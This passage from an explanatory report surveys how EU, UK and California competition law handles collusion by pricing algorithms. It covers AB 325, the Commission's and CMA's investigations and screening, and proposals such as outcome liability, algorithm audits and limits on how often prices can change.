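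Even a finding of collective dominance would leave most of the gap in the law, because holding a dominant position is legal. The guidelines cover only abuses that exclude competitors. They would help an authority if two chains with coordinated prices drove out a discounter by unfair means. If the chains only charged too much, the authority would have to prove a different abuse, such as excessive pricing, for which the guidelines provide no test. The dominant position must also cover a substantial part of the EU's internal market. A region or even a port can qualify, but two petrol stations in a small town probably could not, although the best evidence that algorithms raise margins comes from such places.

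The Commission acknowledges that enforcement on this basis has been rare. The guidelines also do not bind the EU courts, which could take a narrower view.

The UK has a more flexible tool, the market investigation. Paul Weiss explains that the CMA could use one to examine coordination by predictable algorithms, even without an agreement or common understanding. Such an investigation looks at how a market works and can lead to changes in it without proof that any shop broke the law, so it suits separate learning algorithms better than a cartel case does.

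### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California's governor signed AB 325, a law on pricing algorithms, on 6 October 2025, and it took effect in 2026. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law applies to all industries, and the data need not be confidential. A repricer that several Amazon sellers use to match each other's public prices would fit the definition.

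However, the law bans using or distributing such a tool only if this is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor *coerces* another person into adopting the tool's recommended price or terms. The second ban does not require a conspiracy, so it might apply to a marketplace that threatened to hide the products of sellers who rejected its suggestions. The law does not define coercion.

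AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's competition law now needs only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and does not have to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs must still prove the conspiracy to win. The easier pleading standard could matter more than the new prohibitions, because plaintiffs usually cannot see a supplier's contracts or software before a case begins, and those may be the only evidence of how two shops' prices came to match.

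An earlier draft from the California Legislature (2025) went further and would have banned anyone from using or distributing a pricing algorithm that used, or had been trained on, competitors' non-public data. The ban would have avoided the difficult question of what each shop knew about its supplier. Morgan Lewis interprets its removal as a sign that legislators feared broad rules could discourage innovation, among other things.

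Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* (2025) suggests that the final law may not prohibit anything that was previously legal, because it requires a conspiracy or coercion, though the coercion rule may be an exception. The law does not cover two shops that each develop their own learning algorithm, because neither program is common to both. It also does not prohibit two shops from independently renting the same tool and voluntarily following its advice.

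### Investigations and screening

In July 2025 Linsey McCallum, a senior official in the Commission's competition department, confirmed that several investigations into algorithmic pricing were under way. Freshfields' *EU Steps Up on Algorithmic Pricing Cartels* notes that she named no company or industry.

In March 2026 McCallum, by then acting head of the department, told a conference in Washington that a "large-scale exercise" had picked up some red flags. Crofts (2026), in *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*, quotes her as adding "maybe some anomalous pricing contact", while Wiggers reports anomalous pricing *conduct*. The difference matters because contact between competitors could be evidence of an infringement, whereas unusual prices would only be a reason to look for one.

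Screening prices can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Simple pricing rules created suspicious patterns on bol.com, while sellers that match each other at a monopoly price may attract no attention. A screen can help the Commission decide whom to question, but the Commission still needs evidence of how the prices came about.

The European Commission is also commissioning a *Study on modern pricing and risks of collusion*. According to the tender notice, it follows up on a 2024 report that found rising concentration, markups and profits in the EU over 25 years. The study will examine whether modern pricing methods contributed to those trends, including by making collusion more likely. It could provide better evidence on the whole economy than the Commission's 2015–16 survey of online retailers, which did not try to measure effects on prices.

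The CMA screens for coordination by algorithms too. It has also opened its first investigation into information sharing through a data tool of this kind, but the case is about hotels. It is examining whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through STR, a data tool owned by CoStar, which is also under investigation. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) gives an opening date of 24 February. The CMA announced the investigation on 2 March.

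| Effort | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commission's investigations | Several confirmed, with no company or industry named |
| Commission's screening | Possible warning signs reported in March, but no resulting case made public |
| Commission's study | Put out to tender, with no published results |
| CMA's screening | In use, with no published results |
| CMA's hotel investigation | Information gathering scheduled until August, with no published decision |

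The hotel case concerns a possible exchange of confidential data through a supplier. A decision against the hotels would clarify the law for retailers that share data in the same way, but would do little to clarify it for retailers whose repricers read public prices. The same is true of two Polish investigations that Wiggers describes, into banks and pharmaceutical wholesalers. Perkins Coie's *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments in the UK and the EU* cites the OECD's October 2025 finding that G7 competition authorities had brought few cases over pricing algorithms, most of them on traditional grounds.

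### Proposals for new rules

#### Liability for the outcome

Some participants at the OECD's 2017 roundtable wanted to reconsider whether tacit collusion should remain legal. For pricing software, that could mean holding a firm liable if its algorithm kept prices above the competitive level, even if no one intended it. Such a rule would cover algorithms that learn separately and would give firms a strong reason to test their software before using it.

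The strongest objection is that a shop could not tell how to comply, because it would need to know its rival's costs and customers to work out the competitive price. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slower shop charges more than it would if both shops repriced at the same time, because the higher price is its most profitable choice. A court that enforced the lower price would be ordering the shop to give up profit, although it had neither colluded nor punished a rival for cutting prices.

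Proof would also be difficult. The German fuel study compared many local markets to estimate an average increase in margins, but a court would have to decide whether software had raised the price at two particular stations, where a new road or a change of manager might explain the increase instead.

#### Audits of the algorithm's objective

Before a shop uses a pricing program, an auditor could check what it aims to maximise and find any instruction to match a named competitor or maximise several firms' joint profit. But in the best-known simulations, the algorithms that learned to keep prices high aimed only to maximise their own firm's profit, as competing firms normally do, so this check would not identify them.

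Auditors could test behaviour instead, for example by forcing price cuts, as in the simulations. According to Paul Weiss, a 2024 law lets the CMA test companies' algorithms directly. The OECD has catalogued auditing techniques both with and without access to the code and data.

A pricing program's behaviour depends on the programs it competes against, as Calvano and colleagues found when they gave trained algorithms new partners. An auditor who tested one shop's program alone might therefore approve software that later learned to collude with a competitor's program. Testing both together would require a realistic simulation of their market, and the auditor would still have to decide whether a quick response to a price cut was punishment or competition.

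#### Limits on how often prices change

Brown and MacKay suggest limiting how often retailers can change prices, which would reduce the differences in repricing speed that raise prices in their model. This limit would be easier to enforce than the other two proposals because an authority could check compliance from published prices without reading any code.

The main objection is that a limit strict enough to discourage tacit collusion would also obstruct ordinary competition. In the earlier example of two shops and a five-day price war, undercutting would still be unprofitable with a limit of one price change a day. To make it profitable, the delay between changes would have to be longer than five days, and during that time a shop whose costs had fallen might be unable to pass on the saving.

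Limiting only price increases avoids that problem, but rivals can still match every cut immediately. Germany adopted this kind of limit for petrol stations in 2026, and early evidence suggests that margins rose.
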